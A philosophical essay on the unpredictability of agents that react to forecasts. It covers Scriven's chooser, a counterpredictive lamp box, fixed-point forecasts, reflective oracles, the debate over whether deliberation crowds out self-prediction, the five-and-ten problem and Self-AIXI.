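In 1971 the philosopher John Watkins proposed an amendment, which Takács adapts to a man, Peter, who reads a forecast of his own decision from a monitor. Let $L$ be the laws, $S$ the facts about Peter's brain and $P$ the forecast that follows from them. Reading $P$ puts Peter's brain in a new state $S'$, and the forecast that follows from $L$ and $S'$ may be a different one, $P'$. If he reads $P'$ too, his brain changes again, and so on. Takács defines $S'$ as $S$ with $P$ added, but this can't be right, because adding a premise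 to a valid argument never removes its conclusion. $S'$ has to describe a different brain state, one in which Peter has read the forecast. The series then shows that a forecast can go out of date if it doesn't account for Peter reading it, but not that it must, because Peter may read "tea" and still want tea, in which case $P'$ is the same as $P$.

MacKay answered his critics in the same journal issue as Watkins's article, and in 1973 he was still defending the logical indeterminacy of choices.

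### Scriven's chooser and the question of time

MacKay's observer can make a forecast as long as it stays secret, and Scriven (1965) held that a secret prediction is still a prediction. But he argued in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* that in some cases nobody can make the forecast at all.

Scriven's chooser wants above all to falsify the forecast, which he defines as valuing being unpredicted more than the difference between the best and worst options. For example, suppose one option is worth 10 to the chooser, the other is worth 4, and being unpredicted is worth 7. If the predictor expects the chooser to take the better option, the chooser gains by taking the worse one, because $4+7=11$ is more than 10. The chooser knows what information the predictor has and has enough time and skill to work out whatever follows from it, but nobody tells the chooser the forecast.

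To prove this, suppose the predictor's information implies that the chooser will take option $a$. The chooser works this out too and takes a different option. So either some of the information was false, or it didn't imply which option the chooser would take. Scriven concluded that determinism, if it is true, doesn't mean that every event is predictable in principle, and he added that under certain conditions there can be at most one omniscient god. He thought one could still explain the choice afterwards.

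In 1966 the philosophers David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, pointing out that the proof tacitly assumes that the predictor and the chooser, whom they call the avoider, can both finish calculating. If the predictor doesn't finish, its failure shows only that it was too slow, and an avoider that doesn't finish never learns what to avoid. But how much calculation each needs depends on how much the other does. Suppose that working out what the other will do always takes more steps than the other takes. If the predictor takes $p$ steps and the avoider takes $a$, both can finish only if $p>a$ and $a>p$, which is impossible. The predictor succeeds if the avoider runs out of time, but can only guess if it runs out of time itself.

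The premise that a predictor and an avoider could both do enough calculation against each other is easy to miss, because two similar statements are true. For any avoider, some predictor could do enough, and for any predictor, some avoider could. Even together, these statements don't imply the premise. Lewis and Richardson accept that every predictor has some avoider it can't predict ($\forall P\,\exists D$), but deny that Scriven has shown that there is one avoider no predictor can predict ($\exists D\,\forall P$). Scriven could let the avoider delay its choice until it has finished calculating. Lewis and Richardson answer that if the avoider may have unlimited time, so may the predictor, and then both would calculate forever.

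This seems to me a decisive objection to Scriven's proof, but it doesn't apply to the lamp box, which calculates nothing and only has to register which button the predictor pressed. Lewis and Richardson themselves say that an avoider who hears the forecast will act against it. They also anticipate the suggestion that the predictor should work out its forecast and then reverse it. However many times the predictor does this, the avoider will act against the last forecast.

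### Can an outsider predict the box?

Rummens and Cuypers return to the disclosed forecast and require the predictor to make it at a definite time before the action, so that speed of calculation doesn't matter. Their diagnosis is that the forecast is itself a physical event. Determinism makes both the forecast and the action functions, $g$ and $h$, of the initial state $U_0$. An embedded predictor has to satisfy a further equation:

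$$P=g(U_0),\qquad A=h(U_0),\qquad P=A.$$

These are three equations for two unknowns, so there may be no solution. An external predictor makes a forecast $P^*$ that is not an event in the universe. It has to satisfy

$$P=g(U_0),\qquad A=h(U_0),\qquad P^*=A,$$

which are three equations for three unknowns. Whatever $A$ is, $P^*$ can equal it.

The embedded predictor may even know which lamp will light. Suppose its program makes it press green whenever it finds no consistent forecast. It can work out that it will press green and that the red lamp will therefore light, and it can store this conclusion in memory. But it can't announce the conclusion by pressing red, because then the green lamp would light. More information about the box or itself wouldn't help.

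Rummens and Cuypers argue that this also shows Scriven's mistake, which was to treat "the information implies the choice" and "the predictor can deduce the choice" as the same claim. In a deterministic universe, complete information about the past and the laws does imply the choice. So Scriven's conditions can't all hold there if the information is complete, because two parties who could both finish the deduction would produce a contradiction. This agrees with Lewis and Richardson's point.

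Victor Gijsbers, whose argument Takács sets out, denies that the external predictor is any better off. It still has to calculate its forecast from the initial state and the laws. If a machine inside the universe can do the same calculation, it can do the opposite of the result without being told the prediction. Gijsbers concludes that the source of the paradox is Turing's proof about the halting problem, and that the paradox does not require the prediction to be disclosed or the predictor to be part of the world.

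Rummens replied in 2022 that Gijsbers's example is technically correct but can't explain every case, because nothing about the lamp box is undecidable. Anyone can work out that when the predictor presses a button, the other lamp lights. He also pointed out that an outsider could switch to a different method, and that the machine couldn't switch in response, because it has no contact with the outsider. Syrakos similarly objects that the halting problem doesn't arise, because the lamp lights at a known time.

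Much of this dispute depends on what counts as an external predictor. If it is a fixed program that the machine can also run, the diagonal argument shows that it fails on some machine, as Gijsbers says. Rummens and Cuypers are right that an external predictor can always succeed if it may use any method or knows every fact. Rummens concedes that the concept isn't well defined and that it may be best to drop it. The definition hardly matters for the lamp box, because a child who sees which button the predictor presses can say which lamp will light.

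Takács sides with Gijsbers and traces the paradox to self-prediction. She argues that a predictor that affects a machine forms a single system with it, and so has to predict itself. This is true of the lamp box, where nobody can work out which lamp will light without working out which button the predictor will press. But self-prediction alone doesn't cause the failure. If someone swapped two wires so that each button lit its own lamp, the predictor would still have to foresee its own button press, but it could not fail. Takács also overstates Gijsbers's argument when she says it means that "no deterministic system" can ever be predicted. Gijsbers claims only that a predictor will not succeed in general, and plenty of deterministic systems, such as the chess program, are predictable.

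### Ignorance, guesses and laws of nature

Ismael uses the term "natural oracle" for a predictor that knows enough to foresee everything, and she asks why a deterministic world can't contain one. Connecting one to the lamp box would be like sending news from the future to someone determined to make it false. She compares this setup to a rocket that fires a probe into its own past unless a sensor has already detected the probe's arrival. In time-travel stories like this, some accident always has to prevent the contradiction, and she would be surprised if a deterministic world without time travel needed such accidents.

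Her answer is that nothing inside the world can have all the information that fixes a future event. In Newton's physics, a list of everything that has happened so far doesn't fix what happens next unless we add that the list is complete, because an unlisted body could exert a further force. No number of observations can establish that the list is complete. In special relativity, nothing travels faster than light, so only a limited region of the past can affect a given event, but that region is larger for later events. Light takes about eight minutes and twenty seconds to reach us from the Sun. A flash that leaves the Sun at 11:51:30 reaches the box at 11:59:50, in time to affect what happens at noon but too late for a predictor that must press its button at 11:59.

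Both points are correct, but they don't explain why the predictor fails. If a thick metal case protected the box from the flash, the predictor would still fail. In *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, Dorst objects more generally that the predictor doesn't need to *know* the complete state of the world, because it could guess it correctly. If it then calculated correctly and pressed the corresponding button, its forecast should be right, yet the box would make it wrong. Limits on what the predictor can know don't rule out such a lucky guess.

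Dorst's own explanation, which he takes from Ismael's earlier work, is a Humean view of laws. Humeans think that the laws of nature are the best summary of everything that ever happens, and that they don't make any of it happen. The forecast and the flash of the lamp are among the events that the laws summarise. So if the predictor has the right initial state and calculates correctly, it must have the wrong laws, because its own forecast helps to determine what the laws are. Dorst admits that this works only if future events don't yet exist, a view of time that is hard to reconcile with relativity. Syrakos objects that laws which depend on our future decisions amount to indeterminism.

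To show that an explanation is needed, Dorst imagines that Avi has guessed the laws and the complete state of the world at some past time. Her colleague Trey plans to build a lamp box, use her guess to calculate which lamp will light, and feed the result into the box. Dorst thinks Avi should lose confidence in her guess as soon as she hears of the plan. Dorst also thinks this is bizarre unless the laws are Humean, because her guess is about facts that are already settled.

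I think Avi can keep her confidence. To calculate which lamp will light, Trey has to calculate what he will feed into the box. But that input is meant to be the result of this same calculation, and no result would be correct. If Avi's guess is true, Trey will make a mistake, run out of time or feed in something other than his result. Nothing has to interfere with her guess, and we can't conclude anything about the nature of laws from this.

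In *Ismael on the Paradox of Predictability*, Garrett and Joaquin (2021) go further and deny that resolving the paradox requires ruling out natural oracles. They compare the paradox to saying "I correctly predict that you will have eggs for breakfast tomorrow" and then adding "and, as a result of hearing my prediction, you will choose not to." The two statements are incoherent together, and no one looks to physics to explain why. Dorst finds their case compelling but would still prefer an explanation if there is one. Ismael gives a good one in the second half of her paper, where she drops the claims about ignorance. Her explanation is that the past affects the lamp only through the predictor's own forecast, so the predictor can't treat the forecast as a report on something independent of that forecast.

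### Fixed points

Some machines that react to forecasts are nevertheless predictable. Let $f(x)$ be what a machine does when someone announces $x$. A correct announcement is a fixed point of $f$, which means that

$$f(x)=x.$$

A fixed point is a prediction that stays true after the machine is told it. With two lamps, there are only four possible rules.

| Rule | After "red" | After "green" | Fixed points |
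|---|---|---|---|
| Always red | red | red | red |
| Always green | green | green | green |
| Obey the forecast | red | green | red and green |
| Defy the forecast | green | red | none |

Rummens and Cuypers suggest that forecasts which affect what they predict will generally have no solution, and that the obedient machine is an exception. But most of the possible rules linking forecasts to outcomes do have a solution. With $n$ possible outcomes there are $n^n$ rules, of which $(n-1)^n$ have no fixed point. That is a quarter of them for two outcomes and about 35 per cent for ten, and the share never exceeds $1/e$, or about 37 per cent. Real machines and people don't choose their rules at random, so the count shows only that reacting to forecasts doesn't by itself make a machine unpredictable.

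A machine can also have several fixed points. If savers withdraw their money when a respected economist predicts that their bank will fail, and leave it there when she predicts that it won't, either prediction will come true if she announces it. She therefore partly decides whether the bank fails.

The box can be told a correct prediction if the prediction is a probability. Suppose that someone announces the probability $p$ that the green lamp will light, and the box then lights it with probability $1-p$. An announcement of 70 per cent makes the probability 30 per cent, but an announcement of 50 per cent is correct, because $p=\tfrac12$ solves $p=1-p$. Scriven proposed this rule for defeating statistical forecasts. If the predictor concludes that the chooser will pick from a certain group of options $r$ per cent of the time, the chooser does so $100-r$ per cent of the time. A forecast of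 50 per cent is still correct, though it gives no reason to expect one lamp rather than the other.

The box has a fixed point because its response changes continuously. If $f$ is any continuous function from the numbers between 0 and 1 to themselves, then $f(x)-x$ is at least zero at $x=0$ and at most zero at $x=1$, so it equals zero for some $x$ in this range. That $x$ is a fixed point.

In 1954 the social scientist Herbert Simon used a theorem of this kind to argue that a pollster can publish a correct election forecast even though publication changes votes. Suppose a candidate would get 60 per cent if nobody published a forecast, and that sympathy for the underdog turns an announced share $x$ into an actual share of

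$$f(x)=0.60-0.25\,(x-0.50).$$

If the pollster announces 60 per cent, the candidate gets 57.5 per cent, but a published forecast of 58 per cent comes true. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani made the same argument in the same year for public forecasts of economic events such as prices.

The theorem guarantees that a correct forecast exists, but the pollster still has to find it. Scriven points out that this requires knowing how people would have voted without a forecast and how they react to one, which the voters themselves do not know. He also objects that reactions may not be continuous, particularly at 50 per cent, where the forecast switches from one winner to the other. Suppose a candidate would get 52 per cent without a forecast, but 5 per cent of the electorate desert her if a forecast shows her winning. Any forecast above 50 per cent gives her 47 per cent, and any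 other forecast gives her 52 per cent, so no forecast is correct. If only 1 per cent deserted her, a forecast of 51 per cent would be correct.

An engineer can build such a jump into the lamp box by making it light green if the announced probability of green is below one half and red otherwise. Green is then certain if the predictor announces 49 per cent and impossible if it announces 50 per cent. The box has no fixed point. If the predictor tosses a fair coin to decide whether to announce 0 or 100 per cent, green lights half the time. The predictor can correctly tell a bystander this before the toss, but whichever number it then announces to the box will be wrong.

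### Machines that reason about each other

Suppose two machines each show heads or tails. Machine A wins if the choices match, and machine B wins if they differ. Each could win by predicting the other's choice but, as in Wolpert's theorem, they can't both predict correctly.

In 2015 the AI researchers Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed a solution called a reflective oracle. This is an imaginary device that is given a program and a probability $q$ and answers whether the program outputs 1 with probability greater than $q$. The program may toss coins and consult the same oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than $q$ and no if it is less. If the probability is exactly $q$, the oracle may answer at random, with whatever chance of a yes makes all its answers consistent. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano used a fixed-point theorem that allows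 for jumps to prove that at least one oracle meets these conditions for all such programs at once.

In the matching game, A queries the oracle on whether B shows heads with probability greater than one half, then shows heads if the answer is yes and tails if it is no. B makes the same query about A and does the opposite. If A showed heads more than half the time, B would always show tails, so A would always show tails too, which is a contradiction. Assuming that A shows heads less than half the time leads to a contradiction in the same way. So the oracle answers both queries at random and both machines show heads exactly half the time, which is also the optimal strategy for each player in game theory.

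The threshold box can consult such an oracle too. It asks whether its own probability of lighting green is greater than one half, and lights green if the answer is no. The oracle answers yes half the time, so green lights half the time. Neither answer is wrong, because the oracle may give either one when the probability is exactly one half. The box no longer defeats the oracle, but it gets no information about which lamp will light. The result shows that machines with a reflective oracle can reason consistently about each other, but it doesn't provide a way to build them, because no computer program can do everything the oracle does.

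### What disclosure adds

An observer can predict the lamp box correctly if she doesn't disclose her prediction to it. She waits until the predictor presses a button, then writes down the other colour and keeps the paper in her pocket. The box couldn't falsify both her forecast and the predictor's, even if it had to. Scriven notes that a chooser with $n$ options can falsify at most $n-1$ different forecasts at once. The box has two options, so it can defeat any single predictor we connect to it, but if one predictor announces red and another announces green, one of them will be right.

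A forecast is harder to keep secret if the forecaster acts on it. Scriven's example is an insurance agent who reads a driver's record and refuses to insure his car against collisions. The driver can infer from the refusal that the agent expects another accident, and he may drive more carefully as a result. Scriven therefore advises anyone with secret information about an opponent to wait until a large gain is available before using it, because acting on the information reveals it.

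Intelligence matters when a machine has to discover the forecast. Scriven's chooser must reproduce the predictor's reasoning, and a machine that responds to ordinary speech must recognise that a sentence is a forecast about it. Intelligence also matters if the machine is selective. Rummens and Cuypers describe mechanisms that reject a forecast only under certain conditions, such as when they detect that the forecaster is trying to manipulate them, and they think people work this way. But simple wiring is enough to make a machine do the opposite of a forecast it has already received.

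Scriven claimed to have "free will", in quotation marks, because he could turn his head left whenever someone predicted he would turn it right, and vice versa, as often as anyone tested him. He called this a fairly trivial feat. Ismael thinks our ability to defy any prediction we hear is a much better explanation of why we think we are free than Lloyd's argument from the halting problem. That may be so, but the lamp box has this ability too, and nobody thinks it is free. A person who defied every prediction he heard would also not be hard to predict in secret, since anyone who knew what he had just been told could write down the opposite.

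## Must an agent be ignorant of its choice while it is choosing?

An agent can forecast its own choices, but many philosophers hold that it can't forecast a choice it is still making. Suppose Anna is deciding between red and white wine with her dinner. Her husband may think there is a 70 per cent chance that she will choose the red, but according to these philosophers, Anna can't think so herself until she stops deliberating. The American philosopher Isaac Levi summed up the thesis in the slogan that deliberation crowds out prediction.

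Unlike Lloyd's proofs, which concern how much computation a forecast takes, the thesis about deliberation concerns what choosing involves. If true, it also applies to agents with unlimited computing power. *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (Rabinowicz, 2002) distinguishes two versions of the thesis. In the weak version, a deliberating agent gives none of its options a probability of zero or one, and in the strong version it gives them no probabilities at all. Both versions allow other people to predict the agent, and most defenders also allow the agent to predict its own later choices.

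### Ginet on deciding and knowing

The philosopher Carl Ginet defended a version of the weak thesis in *Can the Will Be Caused?* (1962). He argued that deciding takes a person from not knowing what she will do to knowing it. If Anna says she already knows that she will have the red, and then starts weighing reasons for and against it, her behaviour contradicts her claim. Ginet inferred that nobody can know her own decision before she makes it. He added that if decisions had causes, a person could in principle learn the causes and foresee her decision. Since she can't foresee it, he concluded that decisions have no causes.

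That conclusion follows only with the added premise, which is doubtful. Anna's decision may have causes that would let her husband foresee it, even if Anna can't use them while she is deciding. MacKay made a similar point about forecasts that their subject reads, and he was willing to suppose that Peter's brain is as mechanical as clockwork.

Ginet's remark about deciding is more convincing, but it rules out only knowing the choice in advance. If Anna has had red wine on nineteen of the last twenty Fridays, she can be 95 per cent confident that she will have it tonight and still read the wine list in case a white appeals to her more.

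### Betting on one's own choice

Levi and the German philosopher Wolfgang Spohn defended the strong thesis. Their arguments start from the idea that an agent's probabilities show in the bets it would accept. Suppose a bet pays \$200 if it rains, and Anna is equally willing to buy or sell it for \$90. Her betting rate for rain is then 90/200, or 0.45, which on this account is her probability for rain.

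Spohn argued in 1977 that if probabilities are betting rates, people have no probabilities for the acts they are choosing between. Suppose Anna prefers the white wine and would switch to red only for a gain of more than \$4. Someone offers her a bet that costs \$10 and pays \$15 if she drinks red. She buys it, drinks the red and gains \$5. If the bet costs \$4 and pays \$6, she declines it, because \$2 isn't enough to make her switch. The ratio of price to prize is two thirds in both cases, but her willingness to bet depends on the net gain, so she has no betting rate for drinking red.

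Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, gives a different argument against assigning probabilities to one's own options while choosing. Anna, who prefers white wine to red, is offered a bet that pays \$10 if she drinks the white. Since she controls which wine she drinks, she can buy the bet for \$9.99, drink the white and gain a cent. She should accept any price up to \$10, so her betting rate for white is 1. If her betting rate is her probability, she is certain that she will drink white. But Levi holds that an option isn't available to someone who is certain she won't take it. That leaves only white, so the advice to choose the best available option rules nothing out. Levi thinks principles of rational choice must sometimes rule something out, so he rejects such probabilities.

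Spohn also argued, more simply, that the probability of Anna choosing a wine has no role in her decision, because she chooses the wine she likes best however probable that choice is. Levi agrees. He says she could have such probabilities without contradiction, but they would be a "useless epiphenomenon" in her deliberation.

The logician Haim Gaifman (1999), in *Self reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, proposes a ban on circular choices and derives Levi's and Spohn's restrictions from it. He models the ban on the rules that Bertrand Russell and others adopted to prevent logical paradoxes. Suppose, for example, that a stranger offers Anna either an empty box or a box containing \$10, and promises her an extra \$100 if she chooses irrationally. Taking the empty box seems irrational, so it would earn her \$100. But that would make it the rational choice, so it would earn her nothing.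 Anna therefore can't work out what to do from a judgement about the choice she is making. This supports only a ban on using such judgements as premises, and Anna could still have an opinion about which box she will end up taking.

### Rabinowicz and Hájek reply

Rabinowicz objects that Spohn's argument assumes Anna is certain to drink the red if she bets on it. Without that certainty, she might buy the bet, drink the white and lose \$10. If she is certain because she knows she always acts rationally, the weak thesis is already false, since she can work out which wine it is rational to choose and be certain of choosing it.

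He then repairs the argument. The offer of a bet on red makes Anna more likely to drink red, so the bets she would accept don't measure the probability she had before the offer. This seems right, but it also applies to next Friday's wine, which even Levi thinks Anna can predict today. A bet on next Friday's wine wouldn't influence her choice if she forgot the bet as soon as she made it. But if she is choosing the wine and the bet at the same moment, she has no time to forget. Rabinowicz therefore accepts that agents have no betting rates for the options they are choosing between, and concludes that probabilities aren't always betting rates.

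Hájek reached the same conclusion in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), with an example that involves no deliberation. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight. If he stood to win a million dollars by falling asleep, he would lie awake worrying, and his confidence would drop. It doesn't follow that he now has no probability for falling asleep tonight.

Rabinowicz also describes an arrangement that could in theory measure Anna's probability without influencing her. She agrees to a price for a \$10 bet on red before she learns whether she will have to buy the bet or sell it, and she has no idea which is more likely. If her probability for red is 0.7, a price of \$7 gives both sides an expected gain of zero. Any other price gives one side an expected loss. At \$6, for example, the seller expects to lose \$1. If she judges the deal by its worst case, she will therefore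 accept only \$7. Rabinowicz admits that people are hardly ever so uncertain, which makes the method impractical.

Hájek has two good replies to Levi. First, Anna may be certain that she will choose rationally and still not know which choice is rational, because she hasn't finished working it out. Second, she is able to choose the red even when she is certain that she won't. Levi calls an option available only if the agent isn't certain that she won't choose it, but in the ordinary sense of the word, the red is available as long as there is a bottle on the table.

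The thesis also has odd consequences. Hájek imagines someone choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq who believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can't assign a probability to going to Iraq, he can't assign one to his wife's worrying either. In another case, a woman reads a file about someone's tastes and habits, forms a view about what that person will choose, and then learns that the file is about her. The thesis implies that she loses her view at that moment, which Hájek finds odd.

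The probabilities can even save an agent time, as Rabinowicz points out, because it can give little thought to options it is very unlikely to choose. They also help to explain why some decisions are unstable. Suppose a man knows that Death, who is good at predicting people, will wait for him in one of two towns. As he inclines towards one town, he thinks it more likely that Death is there, which gives him a reason to prefer the other. In 1990 the philosopher Brian Skyrms modelled deliberation as a process in which an agent keeps revising the probabilities of its options according to how good the options look. If the two towns are otherwise alike, the man can settle at one half for each, a fixed point where he has no reason to revise further. Spohn replied to Rabinowicz that decision theory isn't meant to describe the process of deliberating. That is a fair reason to leave the probabilities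 out of decision theory, but not a reason to think that agents don't have them.

### What is left of the thesis

Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, defend a more modest version. They first argue that gaps in an agent's probabilities are harmless. Miss Marple, for example, was 75 per cent confident before lunch that the butler did it, but she found new evidence at lunch and is still thinking it over. It would be misleading to report that she is 75 per cent confident, and she doesn't yet have a new figure. Deliberation is also a way of updating one's probabilities, so we should expect gaps there too.

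A faster thinker would have shorter gaps, so Liu and Price add a reason from the philosopher Richard Moran that doesn't depend on speed. If someone asks Anna whether she believes it will rain, she normally looks at the sky, not into her own mind. Similarly, if someone asks what she is going to drink while she is still choosing, she answers by considering the wines. Liu and Price give the example of a guest at a bed and breakfast. The owner asks whether he will have toast, and then whether he expects to order toast today. For the guest, the second question just repeats the first, because he can answer it only by deciding. An app on his phone might predict his breakfasts, but Liu and Price don't count it as part of the agent, since it takes no responsibility for what he orders.

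This seems right as an account of how people normally answer such questions, but it no longer implies ignorance. The adding machine described earlier forecasts its decision with one routine while it decides with another. Liu and Price could say that the forecasting routine, like the phone app, isn't part of the agent that decides, but the machine as a whole would still print a correct forecast before deciding. They accept that the thesis fails on some understandings of "agent" and "credence", and in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (2018) they say that disagreements about it are often terminological.

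Vavova describes the thesis as a claim about what an agent can rationally take into account, which is easier to defend than a claim about which probabilities an agent can have. The philosopher James Joyce, who rejects Levi's thesis, agrees that "I am likely to do this, so I should do it" is always bad reasoning. But predictions about later choices can be good reasons for a choice now. Someone who knows she will eat a whole cake if she buys one may have a good reason not to buy it.

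Askell (2019), in *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, proposes another weaker thesis. It says that nobody can always predict an agent who is free to choose between her options, even with full information about her and even if she uses no random procedure. Under this thesis, an agent can still predict many of her own choices correctly. The thesis also applies to observers, so it is closer to the results about Scriven's chooser and the lamp box than to Levi's thesis.

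### Epistemic freedom

In *Epistemic Freedom* (1989), the philosopher David Velleman argued that an agent is entitled to believe any of several things about its next action. According to *Free Will XV*, Holton's lecture notes on the article, Velleman takes an intention to be a belief that makes itself true. Anna's intention to drink red wine, for example, is her belief that she will drink red because she has that belief. If she forms it, she will drink red, and if she forms the corresponding belief about white, she will drink white, so she will be right either way.

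Anna is therefore like the obedient lamp box, which lights whichever lamp someone announces. Both "red" and "white" are fixed points, and the evidence available before she decides doesn't oblige her to believe either one. It is normally irrational to believe something without evidence, but here her belief about what she will choose is itself the evidence.

This doesn't require more than one possible future. Suppose the past and the laws of nature determine that Anna will believe she is going to drink white. Even so, if she had believed she was going to drink red, she would have been right. Velleman thinks people confuse this freedom to believe different things with a future that is really open. On his account, an agent doesn't have to be ignorant of its choice while choosing, because deciding consists in making a prediction.

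The account depends on beliefs that cause the action. Anna can't jump three metres into the air just by believing that she will. Even for things she can do, she needs some motive to act as she expects, and Velleman suggests that people have a strong desire to understand and anticipate their own behaviour. That may explain why Anna would feel silly ordering white just after saying she would order red. It is less clear that all intentions are beliefs, since a smoker can intend to stop tomorrow and seriously doubt that he will.

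Alison Fernandes argues in *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom* that accounts on which evidence doesn't constrain agents face significant problems. She considers ignorance a more promising explanation, on which agents seem free partly because their evidence leaves open how they will decide. This explanation uses Levi's conditions for deliberation only to explain why people seem free, so it can be true even if they aren't.

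### The five-and-ten problem

Researchers who study how a machine could reason about a world that contains it have found a case in which self-knowledge seems to do harm. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant discuss it in *Embedded Agency* (2019). A \$5 note and a \$10 note are on a table, and a machine may take one of them. It knows its own program and the rule that it gets whatever it takes. Let $A$ be the note it takes and $U$ the money it ends up with. One simple design searches through a very long list of proofs for a proof of the following sentence $S$:

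$$(A=5 \rightarrow U=5)\ \text{and}\ (A=10 \rightarrow U=0).$$

If the machine finds a proof, it takes the \$5, because taking the \$10 apparently leaves it with nothing. Otherwise it takes the \$10. Although $S$ looks false, which suggests the machine will find no proof, "if $X$, then $Y$" counts as true in formal logic whenever $X$ is false. So if the machine doesn't take the \$10, "if it takes the \$10, it gets nothing" is true.

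This makes the following argument possible.

1. Suppose there is a proof of $S$ on the machine's list.
2. The machine will find the proof and take the \$5.
3. It will then have \$5, so the first half of $S$ is true. It won't have taken the \$10, so the second half is true as well.
4. So if $S$ is provable, $S$ is true.

The machine's own proof system can carry out this argument. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved that if such a system can prove "if $S$ is provable, then $S$ is true", it can also prove $S$. (A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length gives the same result if the list is long enough.) So there is a proof of $S$, and the machine finds it and takes the \$5. It has made no logical error, and everything it proved is true.

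One remedy keeps the machine from proving what it will do. Before it compares the notes, it looks for a proof that it won't take the \$5, and if it finds one, it takes the \$5. It then does the same for the \$10. If the proof system is consistent, the machine never finds such a proof, because it would then make the proven statement false. With suitable limits on the searches, this blocks the argument at step 2, because the proof system can't rule out that the new rule will make the machine take the \$10. The rule is in effect a counterpredictive device directed at the machine's own proofs, and it enforces something like Levi's weak thesis.

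The same difficulty arises with probabilities. A common definition of the probability of getting $U$ given action $A$ divides the probability of both by the probability of $A$. If the machine is certain that it won't take the \$10, the definition requires dividing by zero. But a machine that assigns a probability of 0.01 to taking the \$10 can do the division, so the problem doesn't support the strong thesis.

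It also doesn't show that every machine needs to be uncertain about its own choice. A different design treats the payment rule as a formula with a blank for the action. It puts 5 in the blank and gets \$5, puts 10 in the blank and gets \$10, and takes the \$10. It can know all along that it will take the \$10. The original design goes wrong because it treats any statement that begins "if I took the \$10" as automatically true when the machine takes the \$5. Researchers haven't simply adopted the different design because filling in the blank is harder when the payment also depends on what a copy of the machine does, or on a predictor that has read its program. In those cases it isn't obvious which parts of the situation should change with the action.

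### Self-AIXI

Self-AIXI is an idealised agent that predicts its own actions as part of choosing them. Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced it in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023) as a variant of AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI considers every environment that a computer could simulate, gives simpler ones more weight, and searches through all possible future actions to find the best plan. No real computer can run either agent.

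Self-AIXI replaces the search through its own future actions with a prediction of them. It considers many hypotheses $\pi$ about how it behaves, and gives each a weight $\omega$ that depends on its history $h$ so far. The probability it gives to an action $a$ is the weighted average

$$\zeta(a\mid h)=\sum_{\pi}\omega(\pi\mid h)\,\pi(a\mid h).$$

For each action available now, the agent calculates the reward it can expect if it takes that action and then behaves as $\zeta$ predicts. It takes the action with the highest expected reward, then adjusts the weights based on what it did.

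Rabinowicz describes a game that shows why predicting one's own later choices matters. Player X can stop at once, which gives both players 9, or continue. If player Y then continues too, X chooses whether both players get 10 or nothing. Even if X is sure that Y will continue, it is worth continuing only if X thinks there is more than a 90 per cent chance that X will choose the 10.

Now suppose X is a toy version of Self-AIXI that considers two hypotheses, that it makes good choices 95 per cent of the time or 50 per cent of the time. If it starts by giving them equal weight, it predicts a good choice with probability 0.725. Continuing is then worth only 7.25, so it stops. After making three good choices in a row in other games, it predicts a good choice with probability 0.893 and still stops. After a fourth, the probability rises to 0.918, and it continues.

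Levi's view allows this, because the prediction concerns a later choice. But $\zeta$ also gives a probability to the action that Self-AIXI is choosing now. Spohn and Levi are right that this probability doesn't affect which action comes out best. Self-AIXI needs it afterwards, though, to adjust its weights, which it does by comparing how probable each hypothesis made the action it took. An agent that gave no probability to its present choice couldn't learn about itself in this way.

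Catt and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, Self-AIXI comes to behave like AIXI, so predicting itself doesn't prevent it from choosing well. Self-AIXI avoids the five-and-ten problem because its actions are inputs to an environment separate from it. The proof doesn't cover real machines, which are part of the world they reason about.

### Does ignorance explain the sense of being free?

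Even if an agent could know its choice in advance, people usually don't, and that might be why they feel free. The philosopher Baruch Spinoza wrote that people think they are free because they are conscious of their desires but ignorant of what causes them. In a letter of 1674, he imagined a flying stone that becomes conscious but doesn't know what threw it, and so believes that it keeps moving because it wants to. Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote in his *Tractatus* (1921) that the freedom of the will consists in the fact that we can't now know our future actions.

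Not knowing why you will choose something is different from not knowing what you will choose. Anna may know that she will order the red without knowing why she likes it, or know why she is thirsty without knowing what she will order. Spinoza is explaining why people falsely believe they are free, while Wittgenstein is saying what freedom is. Wittgenstein thought we can't know our future actions because no future event follows logically from present ones. That is also true of tomorrow's weather, so it can't distinguish free actions from other events.

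An online post, *The Ammann Hypothesis*, suggests a mechanism for the feeling of free will and credits the idea to Nora Ammann. A simple process can be hard to predict for someone who sees only its output. Suppose a machine has two hidden states. In state A it always prints 0, then is equally likely to stay in A or move to state B. In state B it is equally likely to print 0 and stay there or to print 1 and return to A. Just after a 1, an observer knows that the machine is in A and that the next symbol will be 0. After one 0, the chance that the next symbol is 1 is 1/4, after two it is 1/3, after three it is 3/8, and it keeps changing with each further 0. A predictor of the same general kind as the machine would need infinitely many states to be exact. The post suggests that a brain trying to predict itself has a similar difficulty, finds its own actions irreducibly uncertain and calls this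 uncertainty free will.

A commenter on the post pointed out that a predictor can count the zeros. In this example, the chance of a 1 after $n$ zeros is just $n/(2n+2)$, so an infinite number of states doesn't necessarily make prediction hard in practice. The mechanism also requires that the part of the brain that predicts has no access to the state of the part that decides. That may be true of brains, but an engineer could connect the two parts in a machine.

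A simpler objection applies to all explanations of this kind. A man with hiccups can't predict the next one, but he doesn't feel that he chooses it. Anna feels free to refuse a glass of petrol, although she is certain she will refuse it.

### Machines that model their own options

The sense of freedom may depend more on how an agent represents itself than on whether it is ignorant of its choice. In *Matter, Mind and Models* (1965), the AI researcher Marvin Minsky argued that a person or machine answers questions about itself by consulting a much simpler model of itself, which leaves out most of what produces a decision. Minsky conjectured that people learn in childhood to recognise and resist compulsion. When someone later tells them that laws control their behaviour, they mistake the laws for another source of compulsion, like a bully, and resist them too. He expected intelligent machines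 to be as confused and stubborn about free will as people are. The strength of a machine's conviction that it is free would then be evidence only about its model of itself.

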